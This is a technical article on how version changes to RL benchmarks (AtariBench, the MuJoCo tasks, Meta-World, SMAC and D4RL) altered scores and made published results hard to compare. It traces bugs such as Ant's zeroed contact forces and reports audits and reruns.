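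They chose a fixed window partly to give every model the same amount of play and partly to reduce noise. They had earlier let Gemini 2.5 Flash play until game over. Under that rule, its score in Demon Attack averaged 70.0 with a standard deviation of 36.3, compared with an average of 41.0 and a standard deviation of 13.7 in the fixed window. In Phoenix, the average rose from 171.3 to 198.0 under the fixed window, and the standard deviation fell from 106.6 to 86.6. The spread shrank relative to the average in both games, though the fixed-window figures come from only ten runs.

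Another reason was that a model's score could depend on how cautious its instructions made it. Fu and colleagues added a warning to the Phoenix prompt that avoiding bombs was the top priority. Under the game-over rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 177.9 to 195.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 239.5 to 243.8. This evidence is weak, because even the larger rise of 17.5 points is smaller than the standard error of Flash's average in the earlier Phoenix runs, which was 19.5. With the warning, the number of samples in which the model's stated reasoning focused on survival, out of 100 per model, rose from 19 to 25 for Flash but fell from 34 to 16 for Pro.

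The concern is still reasonable, since survival brings more chances to score in many Atari games. But in a fixed window, a model that dies loses little more than the time it takes to get going again, so a reckless player that scores quickly can beat a careful one that would have won a longer game. The results measure scoring over half a minute, so they aren't comparable with 30-minute scores or suitable for the usual human-normalised formula.

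Fu and colleagues avoided that mistake when they compared the language models with ordinary RL agents. They ran publicly available agents, each trained on a single game, under the same 30-second limit and also without sticky actions. These agents ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average ranks among the language models.

The weaker models had trouble with resets during a run. In AtariBench, the model normally receives a text message when it loses a life or earns points. When Fu and colleagues removed these messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to serve the next ball in Breakout and stood idle for the rest of the run. Its average score fell from 2.3 points to 1.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with and without the messages.

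## MuJoCo tasks from version 0 to version 5, 2016 to 2026

The MuJoCo robot tasks have had six numbered versions since 2016. Several disruptive changes reached users without a change to the task ID, mostly through the physics engine, which the ID does not specify.

A change can enter at five places, and each affects scores differently:

- A new engine can alter any outcome.
- New bindings should alter nothing, but they have tended to arrive together with a new engine.
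- An edited robot model changes the motion even if the engine stays the same.
- New reward code gives the same movement a different score.
- With new observation code, the same movement keeps its score, but agents may learn to move differently.

### Versions and dates

| Date | Release | What changed | New ID? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Version 0 | First release | |
| Soon after | Version 1 | Configuration errors; robot episodes extended to 1,000 steps | Yes |
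| January 2018 | Version 2 | Engine and bindings | Yes |
| February 2019 | Version 3 | New options for reward weights, starting noise and robot file | Yes |
| By June 2019 | MuJoCo 2.0 | Engine; contact forces in Ant and Humanoid become zero | No |
| October 2021 | Gym 0.21 | Humanoid's robot model | No |
| May 2022 | Version 4 | Bindings; Ant's observation and contact penalty | Yes |
| Before October 2024 | MuJoCo 3.0 | Engine; collisions fail in Pusher | No |
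| October 2024 | Version 5 | Walker2d's robot model; several rewards and observations | Yes |
| February 2026 | MuJoCo 3.5 | Engine; distance at which contact begins | No |

Version 2 required mujoco-py 1.50, which OpenAI's *Releases* page describes as a full rewrite of the bindings and an upgrade to the MuJoCo 1.50 engine. In its log entry for 24 January 2018, OpenAI said it expected similar performance but warned that changes in MuJoCo would probably cause differences. It is therefore hard to tell whether a difference between version 1 and version 2 scores comes from the new physics or from a possible mistake in the rewritten bindings.

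Version 3 let researchers adjust a task when loading it. The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 dates version 3 to 2018, but OpenAI's log gives 26 February 2019. Version 4 followed DeepMind's release of its own Python package for MuJoCo and removed the ability to edit the robot, which version 5 restored. Gymnasium no longer includes versions 0 and 1, so rerunning the earliest experiments requires an old copy of Gym.

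In 2021, Gym 0.21 slightly altered the robot model in both Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3, and training results from before and after are not comparable, according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page. The change is easy to miss because the IDs stayed the same and the release notes don't mention it. The same release gave the much simpler Pendulum task a new ID for a minor correction to its physics, which the notes do list.

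### How the contact forces disappeared

In Ant, an agent drives a four-legged robot through eight motors and earns reward for moving forward. Versions 2 and 3 gave it 111 numbers at each step. The first 27 described the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and the other 84 described external forces, such as the push of the ground against a foot. For each of 14 bodies there were three components of force and three of torque, which makes 84. (One of the 14 is the world itself, whose readings are always zero.)

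On 20 June 2019, the GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that all 84 contact-force values were zero. pratikac had run the robot with random actions and pointed out that some force should register when the ant stands on the ground. Another user soon reported the same fault in Humanoid and traced it to a change described in the notes for MuJoCo 2.0. Earlier versions of the engine calculated contact forces at every step by calling the function mj_rnePostConstraint. MuJoCo 2.0 called it only if the robot model contained a force-related sensor. Gym kept reading the array that had previously held the forces. The array still existed and had the right size, so nothing raised an error.

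Ant lost 76% of its observation this way, but a smaller share of its information. The engine computes contact forces from the robot's position, motion and motor torques, so an agent could infer most of what the readings contain from the rest, though the readings provide it in a more convenient form.

The fault also changed the reward. Ant subtracts a contact penalty, which equals a weight of 0.0005 times the sum of the squared force readings, after clipping each reading to between −1 and 1. With 78 readings that can differ from zero, the penalty cannot exceed

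78 × 1² × 0.0005 = 0.039 points per step,

or 39 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Good agents score several thousand in Ant, so the missing penalty could hardly have changed a ranking by simple addition.

Humanoid's penalty has a much higher ceiling. Its weight is only 0.0000005, but the task does not clip the individual forces, so the penalty can reach its limit of 10 points per step if the squared forces sum to 20 million. The robot earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so the penalty for hard impacts could in principle exceed the reward for standing. This assumes that the limit applies to the weighted penalty, as described in the list of arguments in Farama's documentation. The formula in the same documentation applies the limit before multiplying by the weight, which would make the penalty negligible.

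### The argument over comparability

Participants in the 2019 discussion disagreed about how the fault affected published results. One worried that algorithm X could set a record under MuJoCo 1.5 and algorithm Y could then beat it under MuJoCo 2.0, even though X would still be ahead under the old engine. Another replied that comparisons across engine versions were pointless but that comparisons within one version were as valid as any others. That reply holds for a paper that reruns every rival method on its own machine, but not for one that copies an older score into its table.

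In a second thread, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2* on GitHub, users objected when the maintainers closed the issue. They argued that contact forces are part of the reward, which should stay the same across supported versions. One commenter had code that reproduced the old rewards from the same states but would not guarantee it, and advised anyone who needed certainty to install the exact versions used in a reference paper.

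Gym's developers responded in November 2019 by telling users to stay with mujoco-py versions below 2.0. That did not settle the matter. In JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, a user who had followed the newer installation instructions, with MuJoCo 2.1.0, took 10 million random steps and never saw a force other than zero. When the same user went back to MuJoCo 1.5, many of the readings covered the whole range from −1 to 1 within a million steps. JamesKCS also raised a practical objection to the official advice: the older engine had required a paid licence and ran poorly on computing clusters. (Another user pointed out that a free licence had since become available.)

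In papers from these years, "Ant-v2" or "Ant-v3" may therefore mean a task with 84 working force readings and a contact penalty, or one where those readings are all zero and there is no penalty. Readers can tell which task a paper used only if they know the engine version.

### Version 4 and a misread experiment

The code for version 4 made the engine calculate the contact forces again, but Ant-v4 leaves them out by default and gives the agent only the 27 numbers for position and velocity. According to the Farama Foundation's release notes for Gym 0.24, of 25 May 2022, the developers had found that enabling the forces produced significantly worse performance. A researcher who wants the forces has to pass the option use_contact_forces.

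According to the release notes, version 4 would also have the same training curves as version 3. For Ant, that is plausible if the version 3 curves came from MuJoCo 2.0 or later. On those engines, a fault meant that Ant-v3 supplied the same 27 useful numbers as version 4, plus 84 zeros, and applied no contact penalty. Version 4 made the task without contact forces or a contact penalty the default. Version 3 runs on MuJoCo 1.5 did not have the fault, so their curves may differ from version 4's.

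The user Kallinteris-Andreas then noticed a flaw in the experiment behind the decision. The use_contact_forces option added the contact forces to the observation and the contact penalty to the reward, but the developers had compared returns with and without it as if only the observation differed. On 15 December 2022, in a discussion that Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default* reproduces, the maintainer rodrigodelazcano agreed that this was wrong, apologised and planned to run the proper experiments.

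The admission removes the reason for the decision, but it does not prove that the forces were harmless. The penalty can lower an episode's return by at most 39 points. If agents with contact forces scored hundreds of points lower, the direct deduction can't explain the whole gap. In that case, either the extra inputs slowed learning or the penalty changed what the agents learned, for example by discouraging firm steps. Only a comparison that varies the inputs and the penalty separately can distinguish these explanations.

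At first the maintainers did not think a new version was necessary and proposed a note in the documentation. Version 5 came out 22 months later. It turns both the forces and the penalty on by default and gives each its own setting, so researchers can now run the experiment that version 4 needed, with four groups of agents: both, forces only, penalty only, and neither.

In versions 4 and 5, Gymnasium now calls mj_rnePostConstraint after each step, so the contact forces no longer depend on the engine's default. In versions 2 and 3, the contact forces are still zero with newer engines, and the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page still recommends mujoco-py below 2.0 for anyone who uses those versions with contact forces.

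### What version 5 corrected

Farama announced version 5 on 4 October 2024 with a list of corrections. Four of them can affect the reward an agent receives or what it learns.

The first concerns Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Its right foot had a friction coefficient of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9, and version 5 sets both to 1.9. In the simplest model of friction, a foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds the coefficient times the load pressing it down, so under equal loads the old left foot could push about twice as hard as the right before slipping. An agent trained on the old robot may have learned a limp that suits the mismatch, since the reward doesn't favor a symmetrical gait. Farama gives no figure for how the correction changes scores.

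A bug made Humanoid's contact penalty always zero in version 4, and version 5 computes it again. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* gives a Humanoid-v4 formula that matches the intended design, but the released task never applied the formula's contact penalty to agents during training.

Version 5 also removed observations that were always zero. Humanoid's observation shrank from 376 numbers to 348, losing the mass and inertia (10), velocity (6) and external force (6) of the fixed world, and the motor forces on the robot's unpowered root joint (6). These inputs contributed nothing to a network's output, so removing them should save computing time without changing what an agent can learn. Farama measured 5% to 7% faster training with Stable-Baselines3's PPO after this change, the only measured effect in the announcement.

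The remaining correction, to a bonus for healthy posture, calls for some arithmetic.

(Several smaller fixes concern the dictionary of extra information that accompanies each step. The entry for the motor penalty sometimes held the contact penalty instead, and the robot's reported position lagged one physics step behind. Neither fault altered the reward that agents received, but a researcher who rebuilt the reward from its logged parts would have got the wrong total.)

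### A bonus for a robot that has fallen

Ant gives 1 point and Humanoid 5 points for each step on which the robot is "healthy", which mostly means that its torso is at a reasonable height. Before version 5, both tasks also gave this bonus on unhealthy steps.

The error adds the bonus to the return once for every unhealthy step. By default, an episode ends on the first unhealthy step, so the error adds 1 point in Ant and 5 in Humanoid if the robot falls, and nothing if it stays up until the time limit.

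Whether that matters depends on the scale of the scores. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists returns ranging from −365 to 5,787 for Ant-v4 and from 96 to 6,583 for Humanoid-v4.

| | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus per step | 1 | 5 |
| Error after a fall that ends the episode | 1 | 5 |
| Error as a share of the range from worst to best return | 0.02% | 0.08% |
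| Error if the robot fell after step 100, the episode ran to step 1,000 and the bonus continued | 900 | 4,500 |

The last row is a hypothetical case without the rule for ending episodes. In that case, a Humanoid could lie on the floor and collect 5,000 points in bonuses, more than many trained agents score. With the rule, the misplaced bonus makes up about 5% of the return of a Humanoid that collapses at once and none of the return of one that never falls.

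The effect on learning should be small as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stands forever earns a discounted total of 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500 points from the bonus alone. The old code also gave the 5-point bonus on the step when the robot fell, and the new code does not. The advantage of standing over falling thus grew from 495 to 500 points, or by 1%. Farama states that the correction leads to faster learning. It may, particularly early in training when every episode ends in a fall, but there is little reason to expect a large gain from a 1% change.

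*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025), a paper on training robots to balance several objectives, describes version 5 in the opposite way. It cites Farama's documentation for the claim that version 5 makes robot control more difficult. Both descriptions could be right for different tasks, since a restored penalty makes Humanoid stricter while a corrected bonus gives a clearer reward signal. Neither description comes with before-and-after scores.

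### An audit of 350 release pairs

Each fault so far was found because somebody noticed odd numbers. For *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (September 2026), Tesfay Zemuy Gebrekidan and Hadush Hailu Gebrerufael searched systematically for changes between releases. They installed old and new releases in separate Python environments, started every copy of a task from the same state, applied the same actions and compared the results bit for bit. If the code for the dynamics has not changed, identical inputs should give identical outputs.

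They counted the same task under two IDs as two environments, which makes 11 in all:

| Environments | Software | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot, Pendulum, CartPole and two MountainCar tasks | 11 releases, from Gym 0.23.1 to Gymnasium 1.3.0 | 5 × 55 = 275 |
| Reacher, InvertedPendulum and InvertedDoublePendulum, version 4 | 6 combinations of Gymnasium and MuJoCo | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| The same three tasks, version 5 | 5 combinations | 3 × 10 = 30 |

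The 275 pairs in the first row do not use MuJoCo, and all of them matched exactly. In Reacher and InvertedPendulum, the largest difference between two releases was 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is small enough to be rounding error. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael concluded that the dynamics had not changed in any of the 350 pairs.

A null result like this is informative only if the method can detect a real change. To check, they deliberately altered Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, in two ways, and the comparison detected both. Raising the mass of its second link by 30% moved the trajectory by as much as 9.7 units, and removing one term from its equations of motion moved it by 10.0.

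They also found an inconsistency in Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. The observation combines joint angles from the end of a physics step with a fingertip position from slightly earlier in the same step, so the two disagree by about six billionths of a metre. The mismatch appears in both versions of Reacher and with all six software combinations, but it is far too small to affect returns. One extra call to the engine removes it.

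### Rounding errors in a double pendulum

InvertedDoublePendulum, in which the agent pushes a cart to balance two stacked poles, looked at first like an exception. In 13 pairs of releases, the robot's final state differed by between 0.045 and 10, the largest value the observation allows. Judged by those final states, this would have been the biggest change of physics in the audit.

The first step told a different story. There, the two releases differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the smallest difference that a computer can represent near the number 1. The double pendulum is chaotic, which means that small differences grow exponentially. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael traced the growth step by step:

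| Step | Difference between two releases |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 400 | 6.4 × 10⁻² |

Between steps 100 and 400, the difference grew by a factor of about 13 million, or tenfold every 42 steps. If δ(n) is the difference at step n, then

δ(n) ≈ δ(100) × 10^((n − 100) / 42),

which puts it near one millionth at step 200 and three ten-thousandths at step 300. In another pair of releases, it grew tenfold every 32 steps. A wrong constant in the physics would have produced a sizeable difference from the start. Reacher, traced over the same releases, stayed flat for 500 steps, so the growth came from the pendulum and not from the software around it.

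A tolerance wide enough to accept 0.06 would also accept real errors. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recommend comparing chaotic tasks over the first steps only.

The divergence matters less for published scores than the table might suggest. The audit replayed fixed sequences of actions, so nothing pushed the poles back once they began to drift, whereas a trained agent observes the poles and corrects them. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), the AA-PDA method averaged 9,349 points on InvertedDoublePendulum-v5, with a margin of 6. That is close to the 9,355 that *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists as the maximum on version 4.

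The differences add up during training. An agent that trains on a new MuJoCo release with an old seed will eventually collect different experience and may finish with a different score. Like changing the seed, upgrading makes an exact rerun impossible but gives neither release an advantage on average.

### What the audit left out

The audit compared each environment ID only with itself across releases, pairing Reacher-v4 with Reacher-v4 and Reacher-v5 with Reacher-v5, so by design it did not compare version 4 with version 5. It also started too late to cover two earlier changes. Its MuJoCo comparisons began with MuJoCo 2.3.7, long after contact forces had vanished in version 2.0, and its oldest Gym release was 0.23.1, which came after the Humanoid model had changed.

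The choice of robots is a more serious limit. Reaching and balancing depend little on contact with other objects, whereas Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper hit the ground with every stride. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael state that their method does not cover contact-rich locomotion, but nearly every documented problem in the MuJoCo tasks involves contact, including the missing forces, the unequal feet and the absent penalty. The null result is good evidence that maintainers have not made unannounced changes to the equations for pendulums, but almost no evidence that the same is true for walking robots.

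### Pusher and MuJoCo 3.0

In Pusher, a robot arm pushes an object to a target. The task stopped working somewhere within the range of engines the audit covered, so it is an example of what the audit could have missed.

In *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4* on GitHub, a user trained an agent under MuJoCo 2.3.7 and loaded it under MuJoCo 3.1.2, where the arm passed through the object. The user tried a series of releases and found that collisions failed from version 3.0.0 onwards. MuJoCo's developers attributed the failure to Gym's robot model rather than a bug in the engine.

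The model's object was oddly light. It consisted of a cylinder and a sphere, each with a density of 0.00001 kilograms per cubic metre. Their dimensions imply that the whole object, 10 centimetres across, weighed about 13 millionths of a gram. The maintainers tried several heavier versions, with mixed results. In one, the arm still sometimes went through the object, and in another, the object moved very slowly.

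The maintainers favoured blocking Pusher-v4 on MuJoCo 3.0 and later. Version 5 had already appeared in an alpha release, so they would normally have saved the repair for a version 6, but they judged the fault serious enough to change version 5 before its final release. Anyone who ran Pusher-v5 from the alpha therefore used a different object from the one the maintainers intended for the final version.

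An engine change can break a task completely even when the task's own code stays the same. Whether the engine is to blame is debatable, since the model depended on behaviour that was never guaranteed, but the change affects scores either way.

### New contact margins in 2026

In version 3.5.0, released on 12 February 2026, MuJoCo's developers again changed how the engine handles contact. A robot model can give each shape a margin, a distance at which the engine begins to treat two shapes as touching. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog*, the engine used to take the larger of the two shapes' margins but now adds them.

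Every revision of Pusher's model in the GitHub discussion has a default margin of 2 millimetres. The arm would begin to push the object from 2 millimetres away under the old rule and from 4 millimetres away under the new one. That difference is small for an object 10 centimetres wide, and no before-and-after scores accompany the change. The distance also doubles for any other pair of shapes with equal margins, including a foot and the floor. Shapes with a margin of zero behave as before.

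Version 3.8.0, released on 24 April, lets the engine return several contact points for a pair of convex shapes by default. Earlier versions did this only on request. Version 3.9.0, released on 27 May, redefined the margin and a related setting called the gap. Forces used to begin at a distance of margin minus gap, and now they begin at the margin. The two rules give the same result when the gap is zero, as in most models. In a model with a margin and a gap of 10 centimetres each, forces used to begin at zero distance and now begin at 10 centimetres unless the model's owner edits the file.

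Some of the audit's comparisons crossed these releases, because it included MuJoCo 3.10.0, but a change in the contact rules would barely show in a pendulum. Repeating the audit with Ant, Walker2d and Pusher would be more informative. This would need only the exact comparison of first steps, not the more elaborate mathematics that Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael use to locate faults.

### Scores from version 4 and version 5

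Versions 4 and 5 both remain in use. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, reports results on 11 tasks in version 4. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, from August 2026, uses Walker2d-v4, Hopper-v4 and HalfCheetah-v4 but scales the robots' masses by factors between 0.5 and 2.5, so its scores would not match those of the standard robots in any version. AA-PDA's results from March include ten tasks in version 5.

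Whether a score can be converted depends on the task and on what exactly one wants to convert. For a recorded episode in Ant-v4, the return under version 5's rules would be

version 5 return = version 4 return − 1 if the robot fell − the sum of the contact penalties.

Over 1,000 steps, the two corrections together come to at most 40 points, but that limit applies only to rescoring movement that has already happened. An agent that trains on Ant-v5 observes 105 numbers instead of 27 and is penalized for hard contact from the start, so it may learn to move differently, and no formula predicts the result.

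| Task | Same movement, scored under both versions | Average score of newly trained agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Same score | Probably comparable, if the engines match |
| Ant | Up to 40 points lower in version 5 | Not convertible |
| Humanoid | Lower by 5 after a fall, and by the contact penalty | Not convertible |
| Walker2d | The robot would move differently | Not convertible |
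| Pusher | The object would move differently | Not convertible |

HalfCheetah is the easiest case because it has neither a healthy bonus nor a contact penalty, and its observation has 17 numbers in both versions.

Published tables can't isolate the effect of version 5 because their results differ in more than the version. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a highest return of 5,787 on Ant-v4, while the tables for AA-PDA report that PPO averages 1,115 on Ant-v5 after a million steps. Besides the change of version, this compares a maximum with an average, and the experiments use different algorithms. Chance also has a large effect within a single version. For example, AA-PDA's score of 3,642 on Walker2d-v5 has a margin of 844.

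To compare with older Ant results, researchers can load Ant-v5, leave the contact forces out of the observation and set the weight of the contact penalty to zero. This reproduces Ant-v4 except for the one point of reward after a fall. According to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page, its Ant-v5 returns observations of 27 numbers, as version 4 did, whereas Gymnasium's returns 105. Like "Pong-v5", the name "Ant-v5" therefore has two meanings, and two agents trained on it may have had different observations.

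A complete description of a MuJoCo task includes the engine version as well as the environment version. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking* lists MuJoCo 3.3.0 and Gymnasium 1.1.1 alongside version 5 of the tasks, so a reader in 2026 can tell that its simulations used the old margin rule for contact between the robots and the ground.

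## Robot, strategy-game and offline benchmarks that changed between papers, 2019 to 2025

Comparing agents on a large benchmark takes a lot of computing time. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experiment on 50 simulated robot tasks took about 25 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and a fair comparison needs several runs of every method. Many researchers therefore copy other methods' scores from earlier papers. The comparison is valid only if both papers used the same version of the benchmark, and researchers have compared scores from different versions of at least three popular benchmarks (Meta-World, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and D4RL).

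### Meta-World's two reward functions

Meta-World dates from 2019 and has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer or carrying an object to a target. An action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. In its multi-task benchmarks, one agent trains on 10 tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50) and is tested on the same tasks. In its meta-learning benchmarks, the agent trains on 10 tasks (ML10) or 45 (ML45) and must then adapt to five new ones. The score in both cases is the average success rate.

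The developers based the original reward function, version 1, on one task, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. It guides the hand to move above the object, descend, close the gripper, lift the object, and lower it at the goal, in that order. For other tasks, they removed the steps that didn't apply. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but on others an agent could maximise the reward and still rarely succeed.

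For version 2, the developers wrote a mostly separate reward function for each task. Each function scores conditions, such as whether the gripper is near the object, from 0 to 1 by how nearly the robot meets them, then combines the scores and multiplies the result by 10. In the pick-and-place task, the version 1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step on success, while the version 2 reward runs from 0 to 10. Version 1 rewards also depended on whether the gripper had closed earlier in the episode, which breaks the Markov property, so they designed version 2 rewards that don't depend on the past.

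Reward scale matters because a multi-task agent usually learns one value network for all its tasks by minimizing squared error. If one task's rewards are ten times as large as another's, a 5% error on the first counts 100 times as much as a 5% error on the second, so training mostly improves the estimates for the first. Version 2 was designed with similar reward scales across tasks to reduce this problem. An algorithm that handles mismatched scales well therefore has an advantage in version 1 that it mostly loses in version 2.

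At some point, version 2 of the reward overwrote version 1 in the software. The success rate isn't calculated from the reward, so an agent that had already finished training would have kept its score. Only newly trained agents would have scored differently, and a success rate of 70% doesn't show which reward an agent was trained with.

### Rankings under the same reward

In 2024, Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo introduced MOORE, a multi-task method, and compared it with two older methods, Soft Modularization (SM) and PaCo. All three are ways of deciding what a network should share between tasks. The SM scores were based on version 1 rewards, but the MOORE and PaCo scores were based on version 2. McLean and colleagues reimplemented the three methods and trained each under both rewards, with ten seeds.

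| Success rate (%) | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT10, as published in 2024 | 71.8 (version 1) | 85.4 (version 2) | 88.7 (version 2) |
| MT10, all on version 1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, all on version 2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published in 2024 | 61.0 (version 1) | 57.3 (version 2) | 72.9 (version 2) |
| MT50, all on version 1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, all on version 2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

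SM ranks first on MT10 when every method is trained with the same reward version, whether that is version 1 or version 2, and ranks last only when the comparison mixes the two. The published gap between SM and MOORE was 16.9 points, and changing SM's reward from version 1 to version 2 reduces it by 13.5 points.

The reversal is less certain than the size of that correction. SM leads MOORE by 1.7 points on version 2, but that lead depends on a reimplementation of MOORE that scored 5.5 points below the published figure. SM would still trail the published 88.7 by 3.8 points. PaCo's published score is also in doubt, since McLean and colleagues list it as 85.4 in one table and 71.6 in another. On MT50 they give MOORE 65.3 in one place and 72.0 in another, so SM and MOORE are either level or about six points apart.

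No formula could convert scores from one version to the other, because the difference varied by method. On MT10, scores rose from version 1 to version 2 by 13.5 points for SM, 21.8 for MOORE and 47.4 for PaCo. Some of PaCo's gain may come from tuning, because McLean and colleagues took each method's learning settings from its original paper, and PaCo's paper had used version 2. SM's settings came from version 1, yet SM also did better on version 2.

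McLean and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate value estimates and show that the value network's error was much lower under version 2. The lower error is weak evidence by itself, because it is measured in squared units of reward and would shrink with smaller rewards even if the estimates were no better. The higher success rates are more convincing.

PCGrad adjusts the network's update when two tasks pull it in opposite directions. Its paper reported 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but McLean and colleagues reached only 70.5% and 45.8% with version 1 rewards. They suspect that the original experiments used a very early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

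The reward version mattered less in meta-learning. MAML, which learns a starting network that a few updates can adapt to a new task, did about equally well under both rewards. RL², which adapts by taking its own past actions and rewards as input, did much worse with version 1. McLean and colleagues think the large raw rewards among its inputs made learning harder. MAML's network doesn't take rewards as input, and its value estimates come from a linear fit, which large rewards disturb less.

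The *Meta-World+* release keeps both earlier reward functions without adding a third. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* page, researchers choose between them by setting the argument reward_func_version to v1 or v2. The page also says that older results on tasks with names ending in v1 used the first function, and results on names ending in v2 used the second. Readers can't use this rule for papers that report only "MT10", or for new papers, because task names now end in v3 whichever function the researcher selects. The sample code in *Meta-World+* loads MT10 without the new argument, so researchers who copy it will get the default function and may not think to report it.

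### StarCraft II builds

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in Blizzard's strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The score is the percentage of battles won. Blizzard has continued to update the game, and SMAC works with any version from 3.16.1 onwards.

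*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) reported the benchmark's first results on StarCraft II build 4.6.2, but some later papers used 4.10. WhiRL, which maintains the benchmark, warns on its *SMAC* page that performance is not always comparable between versions. WhiRL also published the data from its original runs, but told users of the current version not to compare their results with that data.

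Researchers agree that SMAC is easier on StarCraft II version 4.10 than on 4.6.2. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes this difference and reruns every rival method on 4.6.2. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) also uses 4.6.2, because SMAC's developers used that build to classify the maps as easy, hard or super hard. The paper predicts that the ranking of algorithms would not change much on 4.10, but offers no supporting experiment, which would require running the same code on both builds.

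The size of the gap is harder to establish. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) ran QMIX on build 4.10 in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. QMIX is a standard algorithm that combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. The table compares the paper's win rates with the original ones.

| Map | QMIX on 4.6.2, 2019 | QMIX on 4.10, 2021 | QMIX on 4.10, tuned for each map |
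| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49% | 56% | 100% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2% | 3% | 93% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3% | 0% | 93% |
| corridor | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Scores in the second column are up to 42 points higher than those in the first, but the build can't account for all of the difference. The 2021 runs also collected experience from eight games in parallel. The two papers summarise training differently too, with Hu and colleagues reporting the best median win rate and the 2019 paper reporting the best median from the last 250,000 steps.

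Learning settings alone can change results more than the differences between the first two columns. On corridor, tuning raised QMIX's win rate from 0% to 100% on the same build. Untuned QMIX almost never won on the three hardest maps on either build, so the easier game made no visible difference there.

Hu and colleagues warn in an appendix that their results are not directly comparable with earlier work on 4.6. Yet they also write that their tuned algorithms beat the results in past papers, including the 2019 one, and take this as a sign that tuning helped. Their conclusion about QMIX still holds because the last two columns of the table compare tuned and untuned agents on the same build. They have no such comparison for VDN, a simpler algorithm that adds up the agents' values. VDN's win rate on MMM2 was 1% in 2019 and 96% in their experiments, and the rise could come from the settings,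 the build or both.

By 2024, some papers repeated the maintainers' warning when describing their methods. *AIR* (2024) gives the full build number, 4.6.2 (B69232), and states that results from different versions are not always comparable.

### D4RL and its recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and doesn't act in the environment until it is tested. *D4RL* (2020) provided recordings for many tasks, including MuJoCo's Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Dataset names describe the source of the data, so hopper-medium holds the experience of a moderately skilled Hopper agent.

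The MuJoCo datasets in *D4RL* have three versions, with names ending in v0, v1 and v2. According to the notes in the Farama Foundation's repository, v2 fixed Hopper's performance and the fields that store joint positions and velocities. The change was to the data agents learned from, so the test environment could stay the same.

The scores below, taken from two papers, give an idea of the effect. The earlier ones come from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its table gives no version numbers but probably reflects v0, the version most papers used at the time. The later ones come from *Diffusion Policies creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which labels them v2. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the data don't contain, and TD3+BC combines ordinary value learning with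 imitation.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | CQL | TD3+BC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopper-medium | 30.0 → 52.9 | 44.2 → 58.5 | 99.5 → 59.3 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 19.7 → 18.1 | 28.6 → 95.0 | 31.4 → 60.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 11.4 → 75.6 | 57.5 → 72.5 | 79.7 → 83.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 36.6 → 42.6 | 37.2 → 44.0 | 42.8 → 48.3 |

On hopper-medium, TD3+BC lost 40 points while the other two methods gained, and its lead over CQL shrank from 55 points to less than one. On hopper-medium-replay, CQL moved from slightly behind TD3+BC to 34 points ahead. HalfCheetah scores changed by only five to seven points for all three methods. Some of these changes may come from differences in the code behind the two tables rather than from the data. The 2021 paper notes that CQL's public code scored lower than the CQL paper had reported.

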